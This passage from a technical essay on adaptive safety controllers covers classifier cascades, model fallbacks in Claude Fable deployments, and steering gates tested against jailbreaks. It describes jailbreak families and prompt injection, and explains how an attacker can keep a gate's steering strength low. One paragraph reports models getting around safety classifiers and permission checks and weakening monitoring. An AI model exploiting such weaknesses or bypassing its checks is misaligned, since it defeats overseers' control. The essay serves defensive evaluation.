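Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone. The error was lowest when the probe deferred about 8% of inputs to Flash, and a cheaper setting still beat running Flash on every input, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Deferring more than 8% raised the error again, so Flash isn't simply more reliable than the probe. Flash was also a better second stage than the larger, more expensive Pro at every budget. All these comparisons have wide, overlapping error bars. Kramár and colleagues also drew the cost curves by varying the thresholds on the test data, which probably makes the cascade look slightly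 better than it is.

Their method for choosing the two thresholds is useful to anyone who builds a cascade. It starts with a policy that defers everything. For each input, it computes how much the error would change if the probe decided instead. It then raises τ₁ or lowers τ₂, whichever saves language-model calls with the smaller increase in error, and repeats this until the number of calls fits the budget. If the budget falls between two settings, the system can pick one of them at random for each request. For example, if one setting defers 4% of requests and another 8%, using each half the time defers 6%. A safety team should be wary of this last step, because a user could resend a borderline request until the more lenient setting applies. The setting with the lowest error never needs randomisation.

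### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic used a different kind of staging when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on its outputs to copy its abilities. When a classifier fired, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. A vetted group received the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted.

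The milder consequence allowed a much broader trigger, because a designer can tolerate many more false alarms when each one gives the user a somewhat weaker answer instead of no answer. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests, and reported that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. The earlier cascade refused 0.05% of traffic. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first is only an upper limit, a session can contain many requests, and the new classifiers covered more topics.

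Falling back to Opus 4.8 prevents only the harm that requires Fable's extra ability. For anything Opus 4.8 can do equally well, the system relies on Opus 4.8's own safeguards. Replacing the fallback model therefore changes the level of protection even if the classifier stays the same.

Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps the arrangement but sends requests to different models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, while requests about biology, chemistry or the development of frontier language models go to Opus 5. No model answers attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Opus can also block a request that Fable passes to it, so a request can go through two sets of checks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the cybersecurity check on Opus 5 is itself a cascade of a probe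 and a second model.

Several details of this service would matter in any controller that acts on whole conversations. After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and switching back may trigger another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Checking these sources is sensible because harmful instructions can arrive through them, but someone who controls a web page might be able to downgrade another person's session.

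Developers who use the API have to set up fallbacks themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the normal success code, 200, with a stop reason. Microsoft's filter also returns 200 when it fails and lets content through unchecked, so an application can't rely on the code alone to tell whether a request was blocked or whether the filter worked.

Fallbacks also complicate measurement. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers couldn't readily tell whether Fable 5 or a weaker model had answered their prompts. A benchmark score then reflects a mix of the two models, in proportions that depend on the classifier. Evaluators should record which model produced each answer and report each model's results separately.

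### An intervention that users could not see

One of Fable 5's original safeguards came much closer to a strength controller. For requests about developing frontier language models, the launch documents described interventions that would make the model less effective without telling the user. The methods, as quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, were steering vectors, changes to the prompt and small changes to the model's weights. Anthropic put the affected share at about 0.03%. With a steering vector, such an intervention would be a gate in the sense of h′ = h + a(x)·v, although its purpose was to make answers worse.

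Anthropic soon gave up the secrecy after public criticism and admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests now fall back visibly, like the others. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but argued that Anthropic should drop this category of safeguard altogether. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises the deeper objection that, under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should make clear when it is not helping fully, but here a component outside the model's control would have made it hide this.

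Hiding an intervention removes the main way of finding false alarms. A researcher who gets a subtly worse answer doesn't know that there is anything to report, and may trust the answer. Even a log of every intervention can't show which ones were mistaken. Each visible fallback does give an attacker a hint about the classifier, but for a safety controller on a public service, the case against hiding interventions seems to me clearly stronger.

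Of these services' designs, only this abandoned one included a tool that could vary protection by degree. The others compute continuous scores but use them only to choose among fixed levels.

### Who may change the settings

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms a missed attack is worth. Kramár and colleagues make this choice explicit by minimising an error that weights false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, misses at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten extra points of misses.

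How the weights trade off missed attacks against false alarms depends on how rare attacks are. The weights treat one percentage point of false alarms as being as bad as ten points of misses. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then in 10,000 requests one point of false alarms is about 100 requests and ten points of misses is 0.1 attacks, so one missed attack counts as much as 1,000 false alarms. If one request in 100 is an attack, a missed attack counts as much as only ten false alarms. A team that keeps the same weights while the share of attacks in its traffic changes is therefore changing this tradeoff without deciding to.

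Many parties can influence how strict a safeguard is, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5. As a precaution, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers also block a band of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this adjustable band a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic suspended access and trained a new classifier in close cooperation with the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities, so much of this extra strictness targeted behaviour that added little risk.

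In August, the biology safeguards moved in the other direction. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its classifier should catch, consulted experts and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. A higher threshold would also reduce fallbacks, so a figure like this should be reported with the miss rates before and after the change. The next month, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a wider cybersecurity margin because the model was more capable. Even so, its safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

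Users have much less control. They can turn off automatic switching, but the classifiers keep running, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead of going to Opus. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that security and life-science teams can apply for adjusted safeguards. Anthropic is also working on making the safeguards for its Opus models depend on how trustworthy the account is, as well as on the request. This would help legitimate specialists but make stolen or rented accounts more valuable.

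The models themselves should have no authority over these settings. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of completions the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Instructing an agent not to touch the controller is therefore not enough. The account it runs under should lack the access rights to change thresholds, response curves or fallback models, or to deploy a new controller.

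When people adjust the level of protection, it makes sense to have different rules for raising and lowering it. An engineer on duty should be able to raise it immediately during an attack, up to a level the team has tested. Lowering it should require a second person's approval and a new run of the tests for missed harm. The team should log both kinds of change with the classifier's version, because an investigator can't otherwise reconstruct why the system let a request through. Protection can also weaken by accident. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks, and they warn that a configuration error can defeat even a perfect classifier. The final test should therefore send requests through the deployed service with its real settings, not just through the classifier.

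## Testing on inputs unlike the training data

A strength controller can fail on an unfamiliar input without any sign of an error. Suppose someone writes a harmful request in a simple cipher, and the controller was trained only on plain text. The controller still computes a risk score, which happens to be low, and sets the strength to 0.03. No fallback takes over because nothing crashes or times out, and the log entry looks like one for a harmless request. If the base model can read the cipher, it answers as if it had no protection.

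Such a silent failure can have three causes. The controller may wrongly score the harmful prompt as harmless. It may correctly score the prompt above nearly all harmless ones, but a threshold or response curve fitted to familiar data converts that score into too low a strength. Or the strength may be high enough, but the steering vector does not change the base model's behaviour on this kind of prompt.

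Users see the same harmful answer in all three cases, but the repairs differ. A wrong score needs better training data or a different signal, and a wrong mapping needs a new curve. If the vector doesn't work, improving the controller won't help. To find the cause, a tester can rerun each failed prompt at several forced strengths and note the lowest one at which the base model responds safely. These invented results show how to interpret the outcome.

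| Failed prompt | Its score is higher than | Strength applied | Strength needed | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request in a cipher | 40% of harmless prompts | 0.03 | 0.6 | Wrong score |
| Request inside a long document | 99.5% of harmless prompts | 0.10 | 0.6 | Wrong mapping |
| Request in a rare language | 99.9% of harmless prompts | 0.95 | None works | Ineffective vector |

### CAST and AdaSteer on disguised requests

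The clearest published example of two controllers performing differently on unfamiliar inputs is a comparison of CAST and AdaSteer by Zhao and colleagues, who designed AdaSteer. They disguised harmful requests with seven kinds of attack. Besides ciphers and GCG, these include multilingual attacks, which translate the request into languages with little training data, and AutoDAN, which automatically evolves readable jailbreak prompts. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each model refused with no defence, with CAST and with AdaSteer, in that order.

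| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 0 / 0 / 82 | 0 / 0 / 88 | 0 / 0 / 75 |
| Multilingual | 67 / 46 / 100 | 14 / 9 / 90 | 1 / 4 / 86 |
| GCG | 60 / 66 / 90 | 88 / 68 / 92 | 90 / 94 / 86 |
| AutoDAN | 30 / 100 / 100 | 47 / 73 / 98 | 31 / 35 / 95 |

Against ciphers, CAST did no better than no defence on any of the three models. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its gate, which they say separates only plain harmful prompts from benign ones. That is plausible, but they don't list the strengths CAST applied, and the result would also be 0% if the gate opened but the steering vector was ineffective. A wrong score from the gate is the more likely cause, because AdaSteer's results show that steering towards refusal can work on enciphered requests.

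The 0% may overstate the harm, though, because the judge, GPT-4o, checked only whether an answer explicitly rejected the request. If a small model failed to decode the cipher and produced nonsense, its answer would count as undefended.

The comparison of multilingual attacks on Llama-3.1 with and without CAST is weak evidence because the undefended row contains an error. The model reportedly refused 46% of these attacks with CAST and 67% without, which suggests that CAST made them more successful. But the seven entries in the undefended row average 44.6%, while the printed average is 38.1%. Changing the multilingual entry from 67% to 22% would match the printed average, and CAST would then have helped. The error could also be in another entry or in the average itself.

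The fall from 88% to 68% on GCG attacks against Qwen2.5 doesn't have this problem. Zhao and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely next token, so a gate that stayed shut should have reproduced the undefended answers. Either the gate opened on some prompts and the steering made refusals rarer, or the two runs differed in some other way. A tester should therefore compare every result with the undefended model, because a misfiring controller can make a model less safe than it would be with no controller.

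AdaSteer also has a weakness on ciphers. On two of the three models, it treated enciphered requests as harmless enough to get some of the protection meant for harmless prompts. The compliance term, which provides that protection, averaged 0.10 for enciphered requests on Llama-3.1, more than for any other attack and ten times its average for GCG. Removing the term raised the defence rate against ciphers from 82% to 96% on Llama-3.1 and from 75% to 100% on Gemma-2, but lowered it from 88% to 76% on Qwen2.5.

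All seven attacks disguise requests from AdvBench, one of the collections used to derive AdaSteer's refusal direction, so only the disguises were new. AdaSteer was also tuned on jailbreak templates, which may have given it an advantage over CAST.

### Small changes around a known failure

*PatchBench* tests much smaller changes and measures harmful and benign prompts separately. It collected 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, filtered them by hand to 15,314, and ran those on eight open models. A safety classifier selected the harmful answers, and a language model ranked them by severity. People then reviewed the 200 most severe answers for each model and kept 50, for a total of 400 verified failures.

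For each failure, a language model then wrote 29 neighbouring prompts. Nineteen are harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations (French and Spanish), and seven versions with changed punctuation, capitals, spelling or grammar. The other ten are benign. Five keep the structure of the harmful request, and five reuse its alarming words. The table gives the percentage of refusals on the original prompt and its harmful variants, followed by the percentage of benign prompts that the tested model doesn't refuse.

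| Model | No steering | Constant strength | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 / 99 | 96 / 67 | 83 / 82 | 88 / 84 | 93 / 94 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 / 99 | 90 / 63 | 68 / 91 | 77 / 96 | 73 / 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 / 97 | 88 / 48 | 82 / 71 | 89 / 65 | 88 / 74 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 / 99 | 87 / 28 | 59 / 77 | 88 / 87 | 66 / 95 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 18 / 99 | 63 / 95 | 45 / 95 | 74 / 84 | 80 / 75 |

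No design is best in every case. AlphaSteer did very well on Qwen2.5, but on Gemma it missed about a third of the harmful prompts. With CAST, Llama-4-Scout (109 billion parameters) refused far fewer harmful prompts than with constant steering, and it didn't answer noticeably more benign ones. CAST uses the same refusal vector and strength as the constant version, so its gate probably left steering off when it was needed.

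Builders need to test a controller on both a general exam and benign neighbours, because either test can show little damage when the other shows a lot. On Llama-3.1, CAST lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam by only 0.07 percentage points, but the share of benign neighbours that the model answered fell by 26.3 points. On Gemma, the losses were 0.52 and 22.0 points. Exam questions look nothing like harmful requests, so they seldom open the gate. On Mistral, by contrast, AlphaSteer and AdaSteer each lowered MMLU accuracy by more than 10 points but the share of benign neighbours answered by less than 4.

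The refusals of benign prompts also indicate what the controllers respond to. The benign prompts that AlphaSteer refused on Llama-3.1 mostly shared the structure of a harmful request, while those that CAST refused on Gemma mostly shared words with one.

These results probably overstate how well all three designs handle unfamiliar inputs, because *PatchBench* trained them partly on prompts from the same benchmark and tuned them on the same families of neighbours. Even so, CAST left between 17% and 55% of the harmful prompts unrefused. When GPT-4o rather than Mistral Large wrote the neighbours, CAST's benign score fell by a further 10 points on both Llama-3.1 and Gemma, although the overall ranking of the methods stayed the same.

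### Safe on plain requests, unsafe under jailbreaks

Passing a test on plain harmful requests is weak evidence of safety on disguised ones. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five methods to steer four models to refuse fewer harmless prompts. They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests, both alone and with each of 25 jailbreak texts in front, which made 2,500 jailbreak combinations. Their safety score, shown here from 0 to 100, is higher when a guard model rates the answers as less harmful.

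| Model | Plain requests: score before steering | Change across five methods | Jailbroken requests: score before steering | Change across five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | −10 to +1 | 55 | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 | −3 to +5 | 60 | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | −8 to +1 | 92 | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92 | +4 | 60 | −16 to −10 |

Safety on plain requests mostly held, and it improved on Gemma. Under jailbreaks, it fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, even though these versions of the methods included explicit measures to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

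To find the reason, Goyal and Daumé plotted Qwen's activations along the two directions in which they varied most. Jailbroken requests lay much closer to harmless prompts than plain harmful requests did. A vector that pushes apparently harmless prompts towards compliance therefore pushes jailbroken requests towards it too.

Their steering used a constant strength and aimed to reduce refusals, so the drops don't measure how an adaptive safety controller would perform. But the overlap matters for any controller that uses such activations. If a jailbroken request looks harmless to the controller, a refusal gate stays shut and a compliance term grows. Tuning on jailbreaks can help, though Goyal and Daumé warn that the gains may not carry over to new jailbreaks.

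### Scores that fail on new sources and longer inputs

Earlier tests by Wang and colleagues showed that the probes had learned the wording of their training data. On unseen datasets, these probes mostly erred by missing harmful prompts. Across seven models, they recognised between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts but still classified 79% to 95% of benign prompts correctly. Larger models didn't help. On Llama-3.1-70B, one probe recognised 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, compared with 7.5% for the matching probe on the 8B model. A controller built on such a probe would fail to protect against most of those harmful prompts, while causing few complaints on ordinary traffic. However, the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

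A probe can fail on a long prompt even when the request itself is familiar. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their Gemini probes on short prompts, then tested them on cyberattack requests hidden in prompts that were typically hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Multi-turn attacks missed (%) | False alarms on long harmless prompts (%) |
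|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 14 | 99 | 63 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe, weighted average over tokens | 10 | 88 | 36 | 0 |
| Selected probe, highest average over ten tokens | 9 | 3 | 26 | 1.2 |
| Probe using the highest single-token scores | 10 | 0 | 21 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 6 | 14 | 0.7 |

Averaging fails because a long prompt dilutes the harmful part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and all others score −0.2. The average is 0.32 in a 1,000-token prompt, which the probe flags, but almost exactly −0.2 in a 900,000-token prompt, which the probe misses.

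Taking the highest score avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores high by accident, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 59% for one of 900,000. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time, which smooths out single peaks without diluting the signal from a whole sentence.

Training on long prompts also worked, cutting the attention probe's misses on long attacks to about 1%, but it took 22 times as much compute. Misses on multi-turn attacks were harder to reduce. The selected probe still missed 26% of these attacks, even though its training data included some. A controller built on a guard model can't be assumed to handle long inputs reliably either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks.

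### Scores that rank well but map to the wrong strength

A guard can rank attacks correctly and still miss most of them. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, such as an email. Biswas set each guard's threshold to flag about 1% of harmless prompts in a familiar dataset, then used the same threshold on other kinds of input. One test used documents with hidden instructions that changed the form of the model's output, such as by making it answer in emoji.

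The guard ProtectAI-v2 missed 69% of these attacks, and a language model acting as a judge missed 80.5%. The judge scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless document about 91% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more attacks. ProtectAI-v2 scored the attack higher only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance, so no sensible threshold would have helped.

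Low scores on detected attacks are a particular problem for controllers that use a probability directly as the strength, as DSAS does. On documents with hidden scams or misinformation, Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 caught 78% of attacks at its very low threshold of 0.004, but the average attack scored only about 0.09. This guard would protect against most of the attacks if used as an on–off gate, but a controller that used its score as the strength would apply almost no steering to many of them.

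Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies and doesn't reveal this problem. For the same guard, it was only 0.062 across the same 838 documents but 0.907 on the 60 attacks among them. With so few attacks, even a score of zero for every one could add only about 0.07 to the overall error. Calibration on harmful inputs therefore needs to be measured separately.

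Biswas also emphasises that the guards' misses were almost always confident, with an average estimated probability of at least 99% that the attack was harmless. This is largely because the thresholds for the three main guards lay between 0.004 and 0.028, so they could only miss attacks that they scored as almost certainly harmless. Even so, a score that low gives an operator no reason to look again.

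A line fitted to one model can also be wrong for another. *PatchBench* refitted AdaSteer and found that the refusal line sloped downwards on three models, as AdaSteer's designers had found, but upwards on Mistral. On Mistral, activations further against the refusal direction would therefore get less steering instead of more. Limits on the steering strength may have hidden much of this effect, but with AdaSteer, Mistral still refused fewer harmful prompts than the other three models did.

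### Vectors that stop working

Most of the evidence on ineffective vectors concerns behaviours other than refusal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports earlier findings that vectors often generalise poorly even to slightly reworded prompts. Within a single dataset, vectors have a strong effect on some prompts and no effect or the opposite effect on others. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors derived from prompts about style and found that their effects dropped significantly when the model summarised text or wrote emails.

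The training data may not be a good guide to where a vector works. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models towards acknowledging hints in their written reasoning. The effect depended mainly on the dataset where the researchers applied the vector. Some vectors worked on a new dataset despite having no effect on the dataset used to produce them. A builder has to measure a vector's effect in each new setting, even if it worked well during development.

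*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) grouped the prompts where steering failed by the model's activations. In 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the model family, the activation pointed away from the steering direction, which the paper attributes to the model not representing the concept for that prompt. In another 10% to 27%, the activations were very sensitive to small disturbances and steering had almost no effect. These experiments steered the model towards particular target words, so the percentages may differ when steering refusal.

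For refusal in other languages, the score is probably a bigger problem than the vector. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that the refusal direction carries over between languages, but that models separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly in many of them. Subtracting a vector associated with successful jailbreaks on requests that had got past refusal made the models refuse nearly all of them. A builder who finds that the system misses harmful requests in a new language should therefore check the score first.

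### A test with whole families left out

A random split of one dataset puts the same wording, sources and attacks into both training and test data. A test for silent failure therefore has to leave whole families of inputs out of the training data, such as role-play attacks, one group of languages, every cipher, or all prompts above a certain length.

1. Remove one family from all development data, including the data for the threshold, the response curve and the choice of layer. Train the controller, then freeze it.
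2. Take a fixed set of requests, perhaps 200 harmful and 200 harmless, and convert all of them into the omitted form. Without the harmless ones, a controller that reacts to every cipher would look perfect.
3. Check on the harmless requests that the base model can understand the form. An unreadable cipher tests nothing except whether the model produces nonsense.
4. For long inputs, use realistic documents and place the request at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. ProtectAI gave the same hidden instructions an average score of 0.600 among 600 characters of meaningless padding but only 0.007 in a coherent document of the same length.
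5. Run every request without steering, with the controller and at a tested constant strength. Rerun the failures at a series of forced strengths to find their cause.
6. Put the family back, remove another one and repeat.

Refusal rates alone may not show that a controller has stopped working. Gemma-2 refused 90% of GCG attacks without a defense and 94% with CAST, so the 94% is little evidence of whether the gate worked. The report should therefore also include the distribution of intervention strengths, as in this invented example.

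| Form of harmful request | Refused without steering (%) | Refused with controller (%) | Median strength | Strength exceeded by 90% of requests | Strength below the level needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 70 | 97 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Omitted language | 88 | 90 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Omitted cipher | 5 | 62 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 38 |

In the omitted language, the controller is almost off and nearly all of the 90% refusal rate comes from the base model, so the rate is less reassuring than it looks. A later update that makes the base model less cautious would leave these requests with little protection. In the cipher, at least a tenth of the requests get almost no steering, even though the median strength looks adequate.

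The report should list results for each family of test prompts separately, along with how often the model refused the matching harmless requests and what share of failures triggered an alarm. CAST's defence rate on Llama-3.1, for example, averaged 63% but was 0% on ciphers. Claims about small families should also be cautious, because even with no failures on 100 independent test prompts, the true failure rate could be about 3%.

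### Can the system tell when an input is unfamiliar?

An unfamiliarity detector ignores whether a prompt seems harmful and measures how far it lies from the training data. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average training activation, and Σ is the covariance, which describes how widely the training activations spread in each direction. A shift adds more to the distance when the training data vary little in that direction. If one number in the activation has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another has a standard deviation of 2, a shift of 0.5 is five standard deviations in the first but a quarter of one in the second. When d is large, the system can raise an alarm and move the strength towards a tested default.

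This should help most when the new form changes the activations in an obvious way, as an odd encoding might. It would help less with a jailbreak that makes a harmful request resemble ordinary harmless ones. The overlap that Goyal and Daumé found is a warning sign, but they plotted only two directions, and a detector that uses all of them might still separate the groups. Dalili and colleagues used unfamiliarity to weaken steering for truthfulness, so their results don't show whether it can detect disguised harmful requests.

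Most unfamiliar prompts are harmless. Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and the detector flags 60% of these and 2% of the rest. It would flag about 20,000 harmless requests along with 60 harmful ones. This may be acceptable if a flag adds moderate steering, but not if it causes a refusal.

Much simpler checks can catch some kinds of unfamiliar input. Software can count the tokens in a prompt and apply the default strength if the prompt is longer than any in the training data. This would catch the long inputs that the averaging probes failed on, without interpreting any activations. Language identification and a check for encoded text can cover other known gaps. None of these checks helps with an unusual request written in ordinary English at an ordinary length.

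Confidence thresholds are a weaker remedy for silent failure, because they send an input to a second check only when its score is uncertain. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested such thresholds on 47,611 inputs, with GPT-5.5 reviewing the uncertain ones. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each system had to send more than 91.8% of all inputs to the reviewer, and 41% to 46% of harmless inputs were then flagged. The systems sent the least certain inputs first, so many attacks they had confidently missed reached the reviewer only when almost all inputs did.

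The exact percentages wouldn't apply to ordinary traffic, because attacks made up 88% of the test inputs and the researchers had made the reviewer so cautious that it flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs during calibration. But the order of escalation would cause the same problem whenever a guard is confidently wrong.

Recalibrating the scores doesn't help an on–off gate with a threshold of 0.5 catch the attacks it missed. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the raw score z by a positive constant T before converting it to a probability. This never changes the sign of z, so every prompt stays on the same side of 0.5. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model, Lan and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the average score of missed attacks from 0.011 to 0.287, but all of them stayed below 0.5.

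A controller with a continuous response curve could benefit a little more, since it would apply a strength of about 0.29 instead of 0.01. That still wouldn't protect a model that starts refusing at 0.6, and the controller would also steer harmless prompts with low scores more strongly.

Better signals may help with problems that recalibration can't fix. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates risk from the base model's next-token probabilities over only the first ten steps of the answer. Its expected calibration error was 0.025 on one dataset with Qwen3-8B, and it outperformed earlier methods on nearly all the datasets and models tested. Before using it to set strengths, a builder should measure its calibration on only harmful prompts from families absent from its training data. The builder also has to choose a strength for the first ten steps, when the estimate isn't ready and a harmful answer may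 already have begun.

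## Testing against users who search for weak spots

Ordinary users run into a controller's errors by chance, but an attacker can keep rewording a harmful request until the controller sets a low intervention strength. If the controller misjudges one wording in a thousand, an attacker who tries 3,000 independent wordings has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that it misjudges.

An attacker can target the controller itself, because an attacker who lowers the intervention's strength no longer has to overcome it. Hegazy and colleagues call the controller in WAS "a distinct attack surface" for this reason, though they haven't tested it against targeted attacks. If a harmful prompt brings the controller's output s close to zero, raising the designer's constant α_global helps little, because it only multiplies s. For example, if s is 0.01, raising α_global from 2 to 4 increases the push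 at a layer with weight 0.5 from 0.01 to 0.02.

Their measurements on existing jailbreak prompts may already show this limit. Raising the constant from 1 to 2 increased refusals from 52.1% to 78.9%, but raising it to 4 increased them only to 81.5%. Some of the remaining prompts may have received almost no steering, or the vector may not work on them.

To succeed, an attack prompt must keep the intervention strength low and still get the base model to interpret the request correctly and comply. A prompt that keeps the strength low may be too garbled to get a useful answer, and one that would get the base model to comply may cause the controller to raise the strength. Testing the two components separately therefore can't show how well the whole system resists attacks.

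### Comparing a gate with an always-on intervention

One system uses a gate that applies an intervention either at full strength or not at all, while another applies the same intervention at full strength to every prompt. How each system handles a harmful request depends on how the base model answers with and without the intervention.

| Base model's answer | Always-on system | Gated system |
|---|---|---|
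| Harmful either way | Fails | Fails |
| Harmful only without the intervention | Safe | Fails if the gate stays shut |
| Harmful only with the intervention | Fails | Fails if the gate opens |
| Safe either way | Safe | Safe |

Assume for now that the intervention never turns a safe answer into a harmful one. Write F(a) for the set of requests that get a harmful answer at constant strength a, and M for the set on which the gate stays shut. Then

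gated failures = F(1) ∪ (F(0) ∩ M)

F(1) is the complete set of failures of the always-on system, so the gated system can't have fewer. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 wordings get a harmful answer at full strength and 600 do without the intervention. The gate leaves the intervention off for 50 wordings, and 40 of those get a harmful answer only for that reason. The gated system therefore fails on 60 wordings, these 40 plus the 20 that also defeat the always-on system. An attacker who knows the whole design can also develop prompts against an always-on copy, and any that work will work on the gated system too.

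Compared with a constant intervention at the same maximum strength, a gate makes the model more useful but never safer in the worst case. It can still be worth having, because full strength on every prompt may ruin the product, leaving a weaker constant strength as the realistic alternative. Krishna and colleagues found that their gate easily beat the best constant strength on fixed test prompts. But against an attacker who can turn the gate off at will, a gated system protects no better than the bare model, and even a weak constant intervention may protect more.

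The result changes if the intervention itself causes harm. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) give a possible example in *Barrier Steering*. On Gemma-2-9B, they tested directional ablation, which removes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Applied to every prompt, it lowered the average success rate of nine attacks from 19.5% to 13.6%, but raised the rate for five of them. With a learned detector deciding when to apply it, the average fell to 12.5%. The detector may have withheld ablation on some prompts where it would have helped the attack, though the improvement over ablating on every prompt is small.

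In general, a gate reduces the number of failures if withholding the intervention prevents more failures than it causes. Worst-case safety is harder to achieve, because an attacker can look for requests where the gate applies an intervention that causes harm or withholds one that is needed.

A strength floor f improves the gated system's position by replacing F(0) with F(f):

gated failures with a floor = F(1) ∪ (F(f) ∩ M)

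If the floor protects 25 of the 40 extra wordings in the example, total failures drop from 60 to 35. If an attacker can shut the gate on every request, the system fails exactly where a constant strength of f would fail. A tester should therefore attack the model at constant strength f, since only that protection remains when the gate is shut. The formula again assumes that more strength never causes harm. If it does, the floor can add failures.

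### What happened to adaptive defences for image classifiers

Researchers who defend image classifiers faced this problem earlier. Attackers make small changes to an image to get it mislabelled, and robust accuracy is the share of images the classifier still labels correctly. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine defences that adapt to each input, either by cleaning the image or by adjusting the classifier. All nine were less robust than originally reported, and four weakened the underlying static classifier. The table shows those four and a controller that adjusts activations.

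| Defence | Reported robust accuracy (%) | Retested (%) | Static classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer designed to settle into a stable state | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Altering the image to lower confidence in wrong labels | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Cleaning the image with a network that detects attacks | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Restoring the image's natural structure | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Closed-loop control of activations | 50 | 5.6 | 0 |

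The closed-loop controller most resembles a strength controller. At each layer, it adds a correction that moves the activations closer to a simplified reconstruction of themselves. Its reported robust accuracy was 50% against attacks a quarter as large as those in the other rows. Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence and measured 34.5% on the original test, which used images optimised against the unprotected classifier. An attack that took the corrections into account reduced this to 9.5%, and a stronger optimiser reduced it to 5.6%.

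The designers had argued that such an attack was infeasible because it would have to drive the corrections to zero. Croce and colleagues reject this because a defence can fail even with nonzero corrections. A strength controller can fail in the same way. If a model starts refusing at a strength of 0.6, an attacker only has to lower the strength to 0.5.

Some of the inflated results came from faulty tests. One popular attack program returned the original image whenever its search failed, so most of the images used to test the defence in some evaluations were unchanged. The defence with the stable layer scored 60.9% on such a set and 52.2% when Croce and colleagues used an attack without this fault. A prompt-testing program could make the same mistake by saving the original request after a failed search. A test is also suspect if an adaptive attack does worse than an ordinary one, because an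 attacker who knows more can always fall back on the ordinary attack.

Attackers can adjust pixels almost continuously, but in text they have to choose among separate tokens, so these drops may be larger or smaller for language models.

### Adaptive tests of gated steering

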